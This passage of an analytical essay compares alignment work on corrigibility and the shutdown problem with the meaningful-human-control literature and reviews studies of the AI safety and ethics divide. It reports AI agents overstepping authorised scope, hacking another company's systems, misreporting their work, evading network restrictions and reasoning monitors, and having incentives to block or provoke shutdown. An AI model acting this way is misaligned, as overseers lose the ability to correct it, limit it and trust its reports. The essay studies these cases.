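If the payment is too small, the agent blocks the switch, and if it is too large, the agent tries to get someone to press it. Soares and colleagues proved a general version of both results. They considered the second "potentially very dangerous", because an agent that cannot reach its own switch might deliberately cause harm to convince people to use it. With a payment of 10, the agent gains nothing by blocking the switch or by getting someone to press it. A payment slightly below 10 would also work because blocking carries a penalty, but the smaller that penalty is, the closer the payment has to be to 10.

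A fixed payment works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If the agent wins a lottery that lets it earn 1,000 by continuing to work, a payment of 10 no longer makes up for a shutdown. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had proposed a method called utility indifference, which recalculates the payment as the agent acts and learns. LessWrong's entry on *utility indifference* credits him with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, but adds that it did not succeed.

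In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent takes an action *a*, finds out whether anyone has pressed the button, and then acts once more. Let *W* be the value of its normal work and *S* a score that rewards shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *W*. If somebody does, it receives *S* plus a payment *f*, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*W* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

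and E stands for the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it would have expected to earn if left to work. The second subtracts what it expects to earn by shutting down. Its total expectation is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button.

In the toy case, suppose *S* is 0. The payment is 10 if the agent leaves the switch alone and 9 if it has already lost 1 by tampering with it, so tampering leaves the agent 1 worse off. Once somebody has pressed the button, the payment no longer depends on what the agent does next, so the agent does what *S* rewards, which is to shut down.

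### What the payment leaves unsolved

Soares and colleagues proved that until someone presses the shutdown button, this agent behaves exactly as if it believed nobody ever would. It therefore has no reason to block the button, but also no reason to keep it working.

Suppose a purchasing agent writes a second program to deal with one supplier, and making that program obey the stop command would lower the agent's utility by 0.01. The agent will not accept even this small loss, because the program's obedience matters only if someone presses the button. The programmers could include a huge penalty in *S* for leaving a runaway program behind. But a lower *S* means a higher *f*, so the compensation rises by exactly the amount of the penalty and the agent loses nothing. Soares and colleagues illustrated the problem with an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a construction site.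 They thought this flaw would be hard to repair because it comes from the compensation on which the whole method depends.

The payment can also give an agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it will earn 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, it can expect 5. It could instead build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The payment depends on what the agent expects to earn when nobody presses the button, and with the arm in place, that only happens when the coin lands heads. The payment is therefore 10, so the agent gets 10 however the coin lands, and it builds the arm. Soares and colleagues called this "managing the news". They thought that calculating the expectation from what would have happened without the press might fix the problem, but they left this to future work.

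Even if the compensating utility were set perfectly, designers would still have to define what counts as shutting down. If the agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger the people nearby, while taking the building down safely might keep parts of the agent running for days. Soares and colleagues concluded that no solution yet existed, and that possibly no simple combination of a goal for normal operation and a goal for shutdown would work.

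Some later proposals change the goal itself. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider an AI whose final goal is to be shut down. Such an AI has no reason to block the switch, but it might provoke people into pressing it, like the agent in the bottom row of the table. Soares and colleagues had already raised this objection to the idea, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome it.

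### Christiano's case that corrigibility is a broad target

Paul Christiano thought that Soares and colleagues had made the problem harder than it needed to be by assuming an agent with a fixed goal. His 2017 post, also titled *Corrigibility*, used the word in the broadest possible sense. He wanted an AI that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI and correct any mistakes, keep him informed about what it was doing, and leave him in effective control of his resources.

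He proposed an "act-based agent," which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. If she presses the off button, she presumably wants it to turn off, so it turns off. It needs no added incentive, because it has no long-term project that a shutdown would interrupt.

Such an agent could be wrong about what its overseer wants, but Christiano did not think it needed to know her preferences very accurately. It is easy to predict that people want a robot to stop when they press the off button and do not want it to lie to them. An agent that is considering a plan precisely because it would mislead its overseer should have little trouble predicting that she would object. Christiano expected more capable agents to be better at such predictions.

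Christiano compared an act-based agent with one that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and thinks correction serves them. If the second agent's values differ even slightly from hers, the two become adversaries, and it has a reason to resist her. An act-based agent that has her preferences slightly wrong still knows that she would want the mistake fixed. When it helps to design a successor, it will try to give the successor her preferences instead of its own flawed copy. Christiano therefore thought that developers need not get their AI exactly right, because an AI that is corrigible enough to begin with will tend to become more so. He called this a broad basin of attraction and compared the AI to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, not on a balance beam.

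Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also co-wrote the 2015 paper, did not want to rely on corrigibility that an AI had learned from examples. He thought people should be able to write the principle down and check it themselves, because an AI that seems corrigible while it is less capable than people might behave in extreme ways once it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replied that corrigibility would shape how the agent reasons, rather than being a rule it looks up and reinterprets. But he granted that learned corrigibility is no protection if the learning goes wrong, for instance in situations unlike those in training.

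This seems to me the weak point of his argument, because the ravine exists only if the agent acts on its overseer's preferences, and good behaviour during training is imperfect evidence of that. The alignment researcher Max Harms also expects a nearly corrigible AI to help people make it more corrigible, but he does not think corrigibility will emerge by itself from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of a podcast interview with Harms, essentially nobody has tested this idea in practice.

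Commenters on Christiano's post asked whom an AI should be corrigible to. An AI that enforces a treaty between two parties would be useless if either party could overrule it. One suggestion was that it accept correction from a court, but that leaves the question of how people should set up the court.

### Intent alignment and the word "control"

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) gave the definition of intent alignment that Christiano later repeated on AXRP. He describes it as a statement about the assistant's motives rather than its knowledge or ability. If an assistant thinks its operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, it is aligned even if she prefers oranges, because it is trying to do what she wants, although buying apples is not what she wants. An aligned assistant would also try to do what she wants when deciding whether to ask about her preferences. It would weigh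 how much the fruit matters to her against how annoying it would be to ask, and might misjudge that too.

Christiano acknowledged that the definition was extremely imprecise. Nobody knows exactly what it means for a machine learning system to try to do something. Its aims may differ from what training rewarded, just as evolution selected people for reproducing but most people have other aims. He found the phrase "what H wants", where H is the operator, even more problematic than "trying".

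Christiano had earlier described his alignment work as part of "the AI control problem", following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but changed the name after some people expressed concern about it. The terms also differ slightly in meaning. The control problem covers any way of coping with an AI whose preferences differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box, while alignment means trying to avoid that difference in the first place. He published this explanation in April 2018, the same year that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out their theory of meaningful human control.

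### Why responsibility hardly appears

The 2015 model represents the programmers only through the agent's observation of whether they have pressed the button. Soares and colleagues didn't need to say whether the person at the button understands the system, has been paying attention, or would be held responsible for failing to press it. Christiano similarly assumes little about H, who can be careless or badly informed. The AI is still aligned as long as it is trying to do what H wants.

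Each literature focuses on the part of the system that its researchers expect to fail. Alignment research concentrates on the AI because, in the shutdown problem, the programmers are already willing to act but the agent may have blocked the switch. Making the programmers more accountable would not help. Research on meaningful human control considers cases such as the driver of an automated car, who can usually take the wheel at any time but has stopped watching the road.

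Soares and colleagues also assume that people will make mistakes when they specify an AI's goals, so they call the programmers' first attempt at a goal "untrusted". Because one such mistake may become permanent if the AI resists correction, they care more about whether the AI is disposed to let programmers fix mistakes than about who made them.

Christiano had a practical reason, too, for defining alignment narrowly. A definition that required the AI to be right as well would include many problems that he considered much less urgent and likely to need entirely different techniques. He also set aside the problem of working out which goals are right.

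This leaves intent alignment with a gap similar to one in the Delft theory. A commander has meaningful human control over a weapon she knowingly uses for an unlawful attack, and an AI that helps a criminal because it is trying to do what he wants is aligned with him. In both cases some other rule has to forbid the act. But the Delft theory at least identifies someone to blame, whereas an AI can be perfectly intent-aligned with a person who has no idea what it is doing for her.

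### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Soares and colleagues wrote about idealised agents that maximise a score, and both their work and Christiano's posts predate today's language models. AI companies describe in ordinary prose how they want a language model to behave and train it towards that description, rather than writing a formula for its goal.

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has models follow a chain of command when OpenAI's goals conflict, though OpenAI said that its models at the time did not yet fully reflect the document. In an explanation of its approach, OpenAI wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. Models should instead follow the Spec and any instructions that the company, developers and users are entitled to give, even if some people dislike the result in a given case. OpenAI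 also says that models should not pursue self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals in themselves.

Anthropic took a different approach in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It wants Claude to have good values and use its own judgment, but for now it asks Claude to give higher priority to not undermining people's ability to oversee, correct and shut down AI systems. Claude may say it disagrees or refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage its work or try to escape to prevent a shutdown. Anthropic's reason is that nobody can yet verify an AI's motives well enough to know when its resistance would be justified.

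In the toy case, OpenAI tries to keep the model from having a 10 of its own to lose. A model that is not pursuing humanity's benefit has no grand project that requires it to stay switched on. Anthropic allows that Claude may care how things turn out and asks it to accept a shutdown anyway. Harms would see a danger in that, since he thinks other approaches have given AI systems reasons to resist by treating corrigibility as a constraint on goals such as making the world good. Anthropic's approach has an advantage if the chain of command breaks down, because a model that only follows instructions will act no better than whoever gives them.

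But OpenAI's approach does not entirely remove the incentive to finish, because every task a user assigns gives the agent something to complete. If training rewards finishing, a step that might end the task early, such as asking for permission, lowers the agent's expected reward, much as the off switch does.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI built a test for this kind of overreach after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures whether it goes beyond the scope it was given. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model released that September, OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

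The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite order in a different test. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain, tampering with software that others depend on. Both results can be true, since a model may learn to respect limits in one kind of situation and not in another, but they make it hard to read OpenAI's 0% as evidence of a general disposition to stay within bounds.

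OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it at the end of September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in the model than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

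Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model could continue a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. It had also improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for the tendency to stop before the work is done. Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

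Jain did not describe a refusal to shut down, so GPT-6.1 Astra may have been corrigible in the narrowest sense. It did badly on Christiano's broad meaning, which includes keeping people informed and sparing them unpleasant surprises. His argument from prediction does not help much here, because a model this capable can presumably predict that its user would want a truthful account of the work, and it still did not always give one.

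It is harder to say whether the model was intent-aligned. It may have been trying to do what users wanted and overestimated how much they wanted the task finished, like the assistant who buys apples. Or training may have taught it to finish tasks and to consider users' wishes only as far as they helped with that. The false reports count against the first explanation, since an assistant with good intentions has little reason to misreport its work. But a model can also misreport because it is mistaken about what it did, and behavioural tests alone do not easily distinguish mistaken reports from deliberately false ones.

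On 20 September, while training a different model, OpenAI had to stop an agent that had got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI successfully stopped the training run, but only about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI then paused training of its most capable systems and, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quotes the company's finding that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The released model was therefore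 still worse than GPT-6 Astra on honest reporting, one of the two problems that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could tell when it was being tested, and in some tests the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz takes the similar alignment scores to mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. Even if he is too pessimistic, a model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, so its score is weaker evidence of what it would try to do for a user who is not watching.

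## How far apart the two literatures are

The Delft theorists and alignment researchers could work on control for years without reading each other. Two teams have measured the divide between two broader fields, AI safety and AI ethics. AI safety includes alignment, as well as subjects such as protecting models against attack and testing them for dangerous abilities. AI ethics covers fairness, privacy, accountability and the harm that AI systems already do. Meaningful human control has only a small place in AI ethics, so neither team measured how far human control theory is from alignment. One team studied who writes papers together, and the second studied whether papers in each field discuss the other's ideas.

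### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three specialise in AI ethics, fairness or security. They searched the papers for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard the papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442.

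The second step was necessary because the search terms let in many unrelated papers. In a test on 225 papers of known type, the terms found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but they also wrongly flagged 41% and 56%, respectively, of the papers they should have left out. The language model did better, and two human annotators agreed with it on 109 and 113 of 120 decisions.

Each paper was labeled by the terms it matched. Of the 6,442 papers, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. Authors were labeled the same way, using all their papers. "Meaningful human control" is on the ethics list, while "corrigibility" and "shutdown problem" are on the safety list, so a conference paper on the Delft theory would normally count as ethics.

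Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people on the same side. If the two groups were roughly equal in size and authors chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%, so authors' preference for their own side is strong. It looks weaker within each group. Safety researchers did 73.5% of their collaborating with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers did 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

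The overall figure is higher than either group's own figure because a collaboration between the groups counts once in the total but appears in both groups' figures. For every 100 collaborations between the groups, there were about 277 between two safety researchers and 214 between two ethics researchers. Nearly a third of the ethics researchers' collaborations were therefore with someone in safety, which is more contact than you would expect from the overall figure.

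These percentages are consistent only if every author counted belongs to one of two groups. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, had matched terms from both lists, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they treated them. If they excluded them, the 83.1% omits the people most likely to connect the fields. If they assigned each to the nearer side, a researcher who divided her work almost evenly appears as a pure specialist. The "mixed" label is also loose, since the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation", and a single match can make an ethics researcher mixed.

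Roytburg and Miller also argue that a small number of people connect the two fields. If Ann has written a paper with Ben, and Ben has written one with Carla, then Ann is linked to Carla by a chain of two steps. Of the shortest chains between a safety author and an ethics author, 88.1% ran through the 5% of authors with the most connections. The abstracts of both the earlier version and the published version of *Mind the Gap!* (2026) instead attribute over 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.

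Much the same concentration would appear in any network of scientists with a few very prolific authors. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was but assigned the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, 86.4% of the chains between the two groups still ran through the top 5% of authors. They found better evidence that the fields depend on those authors by removing them from the network. The share of collaborations that stayed on one side rose from 83.1% to 85.8% without the 100 best-connected authors, and to 90.7% without the top 400.

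Over longer distances the gap almost closes. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could reach each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were assigned at random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors could do so, so the ethics researchers were not especially close to one another either. Within seven steps, 33.8% of pairs from different fields could reach each other, compared with an average of 34.8% of pairs from the same field, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

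Co-authorship is a strict measure of contact. A philosopher who reads alignment papers every week but always writes alone has no connections in this network. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship rather than citations because they consider citations a noisier signal. They present their result as evidence of social and institutional separation, and it leaves open how much ideas spread between the fields.

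### Who discusses the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of AI ethics and safety papers. They collected all 1,775 papers that two AI ethics conferences published from 2018 to July 2025. Their 1,780 safety papers came from 35 laboratories and other organisations, individual researchers, and an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work.

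They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, give each paper two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. The integration score measures how far it brings the concerns of both fields into one framework. Counting 3 and 4 as high on each score divides the papers into four groups. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was not online.

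| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4% of the total. One confrontational paper argues that worries about losing control of AI assume that the technology works, when deployed systems often do not. In one coexistence paper, Huang and colleagues asked members of the public to deliberate on how a language model should behave. They used an idea from ethics, that developers should not decide this alone, as a method of alignment, but said little about safety researchers' concerns. In a 2020 bridging paper, Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones creates needless conflict between two communities.

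Ethics papers made up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers, and safety papers made up 38 of the 59 bridging papers.

A paper can mention the other field and still count as disengaged in this sense. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field or its literature somewhere. These are the closest figures in either study to a cross-citation rate. Most of these references are brief, and about 21% of all the ethics papers and 34% of all the safety papers mention the other field but still count as disengaged.

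Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scoring was strict. They instructed the model not to count a shared topic as engagement, so an ethics paper about alignment gets the lowest score unless it addresses safety research as a field. They also had no equivalent of Roytburg and Miller's random labels. Most academic papers are narrow, and a paper on a fairer way to rank job applicants may have no reason to discuss the risk of losing control of AI. Without a figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, it is hard to tell whether 95.4% is unusual.

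Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three small groups and 100 of the others, 272 in total. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later numbers are weaker evidence because the model had influenced the people checking it.

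This makes the borders between the small groups uncertain, so 59 is a rough number. The size of the large group is much more certain. Even if 3% of its papers, about 100, belonged elsewhere, disengagement would still account for more than 92%.

Researchers who connect the fields often do so by writing about values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and human preferences, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the bridging papers is about making models robust against errors and attacks, while 20% of the disengaged papers are.

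The two fields meet less often over human control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a second OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, label the risks and remedies central to each of the 163 papers in the small groups. Going by their percentages, the model gave the label for human oversight and decision authority to 12 of the bridging papers, 7 of the coexistence papers and 4 of the confrontational ones. That makes 23 papers, out of more than 3,500, that relate the two fields in some way and also deal substantially with which decisions people should keep.

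Even when both fields study people working with AI, they tend to worry about different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found ethics researchers more openly concerned with harm to the people who deal with an agent, and safety researchers more concerned with what an agent does by itself or with other agents. The purchasing manager from the first section would interest ethics researchers because she trusts the agent too much, and safety researchers because the agent might split an order to avoid needing her approval.

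Some signs suggest that the fields are converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of titles and abstracts year by year and found that the two sets of papers became more alike, mainly because safety papers moved towards ethics. They warn that part of this may come from researchers using the same AI tools to write. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI also now runs a conference for both fields. Roytburg and Miller, who published their paper in its proceedings, note that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

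### Where human control theory falls outside both counts

Roytburg and Miller included only conference papers, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences. Most of the founding texts on meaningful human control appeared in journals such as *Ethics and Information Technology* and *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, so neither study could have included them as ethics papers.

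Alignment research is better represented, but unevenly. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's safety papers include the 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, whereas Roytburg and Miller's coverage starts five years after it. Neither study includes forum posts, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are missing. This leaves out the posts in which Christiano set out his broad notion of corrigibility and his definition of intent alignment.

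The gap between human control theory and alignment could therefore be wider than the one between ethics and safety, because a philosopher who publishes in ethics journals is less likely to meet alignment researchers than someone who presents at a machine learning conference. It could also be narrower, because human control theorists and alignment researchers both write about controlling autonomous systems, while a researcher who studies bias in facial recognition may share no subject with one who studies the shutdown problem.

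Roytburg and Miller's data could answer part of this question. "Meaningful human control" is on one of their lists of terms and "corrigibility" is on the other, so someone could count the conference papers that use both. Roytburg and Miller report only the total of 609 papers that match at least one term from each list, and a paper could be counted for mentioning "copyright" and "jailbreaking". Their method also scores papers by vocabulary, so a paper that uses "AI control" gets a point for safety and one that uses "human-in-the-loop" gets a point for ethics, even if both are about the same problem.

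### What one paper on human control cites

Reference lists give more direct evidence of who reads whom. The paper by Baum and colleagues is a good one to examine because it applies the Delft theory's tracking condition to AI agents, and so has as much reason as any work on meaningful human control to cite alignment research.

Baum and colleagues list 83 works. Eight of them belong to the meaningful human control literature, including the 2018 founding article and the articles by Matthias and Sparrow. About thirty are works of general philosophy or legal theory that have nothing to do with AI, such as Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and John Rawls's *Political Liberalism*. Seven have titles about alignment or the controllability of AI.

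Baum wrote or co-wrote three of those seven. He alone wrote a classification of alignment problems. With Uth and others, he wrote a short paper on how a principal can tell an agent what she wants of it, and with Jahn and others he designed an agent that keeps moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of its goals. The philosopher Iason Gabriel wrote or co-wrote three more: a 2020 article on values and alignment, a 2025 article with Geoff Keeling, and a 2025 paper with Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the study of 3,555 papers. The last is a 2026 position paper by Li, Feng and Sun on controllability, meaning whether people can stop, redirect or restrict a running system.

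| Work on the list | What Baum and colleagues use it for | Where they cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Gabriel, 2020 | To support the claim that alignment makes an agent responsive to reasons | One sentence in the main text |
| Baum, 2026 | The same claim | The same sentence |
| Gabriel and Keeling, 2025 | To compare their own approach with choosing principles for AI through fair procedures | A footnote |
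| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025 | To show that recent agents have new abilities | A group of five citations in the introduction |
| Li, Feng and Sun, 2026 | To show that engineers have reached a similar diagnosis, and to support limits imposed from outside the agent | A footnote and one sentence in the main text |
| Baum, Uth and colleagues, 2026 | As the basis for their idea of a principal's written instructions | The introduction and the central argument |
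| Jahn and colleagues, 2026 | As an example of building moral limits into an agent | Several passages |

Baum and colleagues rely most on two of their own works. They discuss outside alignment research mainly in footnotes, and the two articles by Gabriel that they use for alignment itself are largely about which values or principles an AI should follow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the fields meet most often on that same question.

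Judging by the titles, no work on the list has corrigibility, the shutdown problem or intent alignment as its subject, and none is by Soares, Christiano, Yudkowsky or Bostrom. A title may not show everything a work covers, and Li, Feng and Sun come close to the subject. But a paper on corrigibility would have been useful where Baum and colleagues require that, when a principal revises her instructions, the change reaches the running agent quickly and reliably. They treat a failure here as a shortcoming in how the provider built the system. They do not discuss the possibility that concerned Soares and colleagues, which is that the agent has a reason to keep its old instructions.

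On Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scale, this paper would probably count as compartmentalised coexistence. Its theory includes alignment as one of three ways of getting an agent to respect its principal's instructions, but the paper contains little discussion of what alignment researchers argue about.

Roytburg and Miller's own reference list has a similar gap. Its 58 entries include Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a technical paper on AI control, but no work from the meaningful human control literature, although the phrase is one of their search terms. They even suggest that AI ethics and AI safety could work together on human supervision of complex systems, and point to ethics research on accountability and safety research on "scalable oversight", or ways of supervising very capable AI.

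These checks cover only the named works, not either literature as a whole. Baum and colleagues' paper is recent and is about AI agents, and one of its authors publishes on alignment, so it probably cites more alignment research than most work on meaningful human control does. Its reference list also doesn't show whether alignment researchers cite the Delft theory. Safety papers in general cite ethics papers more often than the reverse, but a safety researcher who cites work on biased hiring software may not have read Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven.

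## Why the two literatures grew apart

Baum and colleagues could have used research on corrigibility, but they did not cite it. Researchers in the two literatures may have had little contact for at least four reasons. They began with different problems, worked in different institutions, had different machines in mind, and used the same words in different senses. People who worked on both subjects help show how much each reason explains. The best known is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who campaigned against autonomous weapons and wrote *Human Compatible* (2019), about keeping control of AI systems more capable than people. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, also campaigned on both subjects.

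### Different problems

Matthias and Sparrow asked who is to blame when a machine causes harm, while Soares and colleagues wanted to build an agent that has no reason to block its off switch. Researchers can work on either problem without addressing the other.

Russell worked on both subjects, but in a 2020 interview with the Carnegie Council, an organisation concerned with ethics in international affairs, he said he would rather keep autonomous weapons as "a separate concern". He feared that people would make billions of them and kill enormous numbers of people, but he did not expect the weapons to be clever enough to take over the world. The one connection he mentioned was that an AI without a body might seize a fleet of autonomous weapons to act in the physical world.

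This is good evidence that the starting problems differed, but they also overlapped from early on. In *A new control problem?*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2022) quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that if we use a machine "with whose operation we cannot interfere effectively", we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we really want. Nyholm reads this as an early statement of the value alignment problem, but the words about interference apply equally well to a commander who cannot call back a weapon. Different starting points explain why few people began with both questions, but not why so few took up the other question later, when it bore on their own work.

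### Different institutions

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers. Wendell Wallach, who had long worked on the ethics of AI and robotics, was one of the few people there from outside the AI community. In a 2018 Carnegie Council panel discussion, *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled that the AI researchers did not really know the people who had been considering these questions for years. People who investigate major accidents and people who study how operators work with complex machines had little or no voice at the meeting. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues later relied on research on how operators work with such machines for their rule that a person's responsibility should not exceed her authority.

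Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM who was on the same panel, remembered a similar distance on the part of AI researchers. At first, she said, they tended to think somebody else would worry about the consequences while they got on with their theorems and experiments.

Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety, and some of it went towards closing this gap. One grant funded a project that Wallach and Russell had planned, which Wallach called "silo-busting". The Hastings Center, a research institute for ethics, ran it. The project's workshops brought the separate fields together over three years. Another grant went to Peter Asaro, who wants a person to decide on every attack.

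Wallach thought in 2018 that the leaders of the different fields now knew each other's work. If so, this had little effect on what most researchers wrote, since 95% of the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected barely discuss the other field. The project was only a partial test because it mainly joined value alignment with machine ethics (the attempt to make computers take moral considerations into account when they act). It was also early, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published their theory of meaningful human control only in the year of the panel.

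Campaigners on the two issues were closer together than the researchers were. CBS News' *Hawking, Musk* describes the Future of Life Institute as focused on possible threats from human-level AI. Yet in July 2015, six months after Musk's gift, the institute released an open letter against autonomous weapons. The letter, reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, calls for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The institute later interviewed Richard Moyes of Article 36 for a podcast, *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, whose introduction credits him with coining the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2023 the institute published another open letter, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

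So an organisation worried about human-level AI had been using the other literature's central phrase since 2015. But the letter uses "meaningful human control" only to specify which weapons to ban. People could sign it without a theory of responsibility, so this kind of contact gave alignment researchers little reason to read one.

Russell's own research centre, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), also covered both subjects. CHAI works on alignment, and its *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) announced two articles, one of which he had written with Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Separate institutions probably did the most to keep apart people who had never met, but they cannot explain why the subjects stayed apart in the work of Russell, who belonged to both fields.

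### Different machines

The early campaign against autonomous weapons was also about future machines, so the two literatures do not divide neatly into human control theorists writing about existing machines and alignment researchers writing about future ones. Russell recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (*Issues in Science and Technology*) that in 2015 Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners were saying that autonomous weapons could arrive within 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics thought it would take 18 months at most.

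The two sides differed more in how capable they expected the machine to be. Russell used chess programs to explain both cases. At the UN talks in 2015 he told diplomats that a weapon is autonomous in the same way as a chess program. People write the program and press "start", but it chooses the moves, and this requires no self-awareness or evil intent. In the Carnegie Council interview he said that today's chess programs never try to bribe the referee or hypnotise the opponent, because they are not smart enough. A smarter program would look for ways to win off the board.

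A weapon like the first program can kill the wrong people, and someone should be held responsible when it does. But it makes no plans about its operators, so they can focus mostly on deciding where and when to use it. The second kind of program treats its operators as part of the problem it is trying to solve.

Philosophers who study robots have often preferred to write about those that exist now or may exist soon. *Humans and Robots*, a review of Nyholm's 2020 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes him as saying that it is more pressing to ask how people should behave around such robots. Members of Wallach's project also disagreed about whether work on near-term problems would help with the long-term ones, or whether machines with general intelligence would pose problems of a completely different order. According to Wallach, Russell thought that some long-term research could help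 in the short term too.

Russell's example of this was image classification. Engineers usually train a classifier to make as few mistakes as possible, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. Google's software once labelled a human being as a gorilla, a far worse mistake than confusing two breeds of terrier. With 20,000 categories there are about 400 million possible confusions, and nobody has written down how bad each would be. Russell wanted a classifier that takes this uncertainty into account by leaving some pictures unlabelled or asking a person which mistake is worse. He was applying the approach he recommends for much more capable AI, but such a classifier would also have suited a doctor using a diagnostic program in 2020.

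The two literatures expected different kinds of machines, which explains much of their early divide. It explains less now that companies sell language-model agents. An AI purchasing agent interests human control theorists because it is already on the market, and it interests alignment researchers because it can look for ways around its manager's limits.

### Different meanings

Computer scientists call a system an agent if it perceives its surroundings and acts in pursuit of goals. Nyholm notes that philosophers usually expect more of an agent than this, so they may consider it an open question whether an AI is one. The word "tracing" also has more than one meaning. In the Delft theory, it requires a person who understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell calls "accountability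 tracing" a hard problem, by which he means finding out who launched an attack. He adds that ordinary weapons raise the same problem, since anyone may have fired a mortar bomb made in Vietnam.

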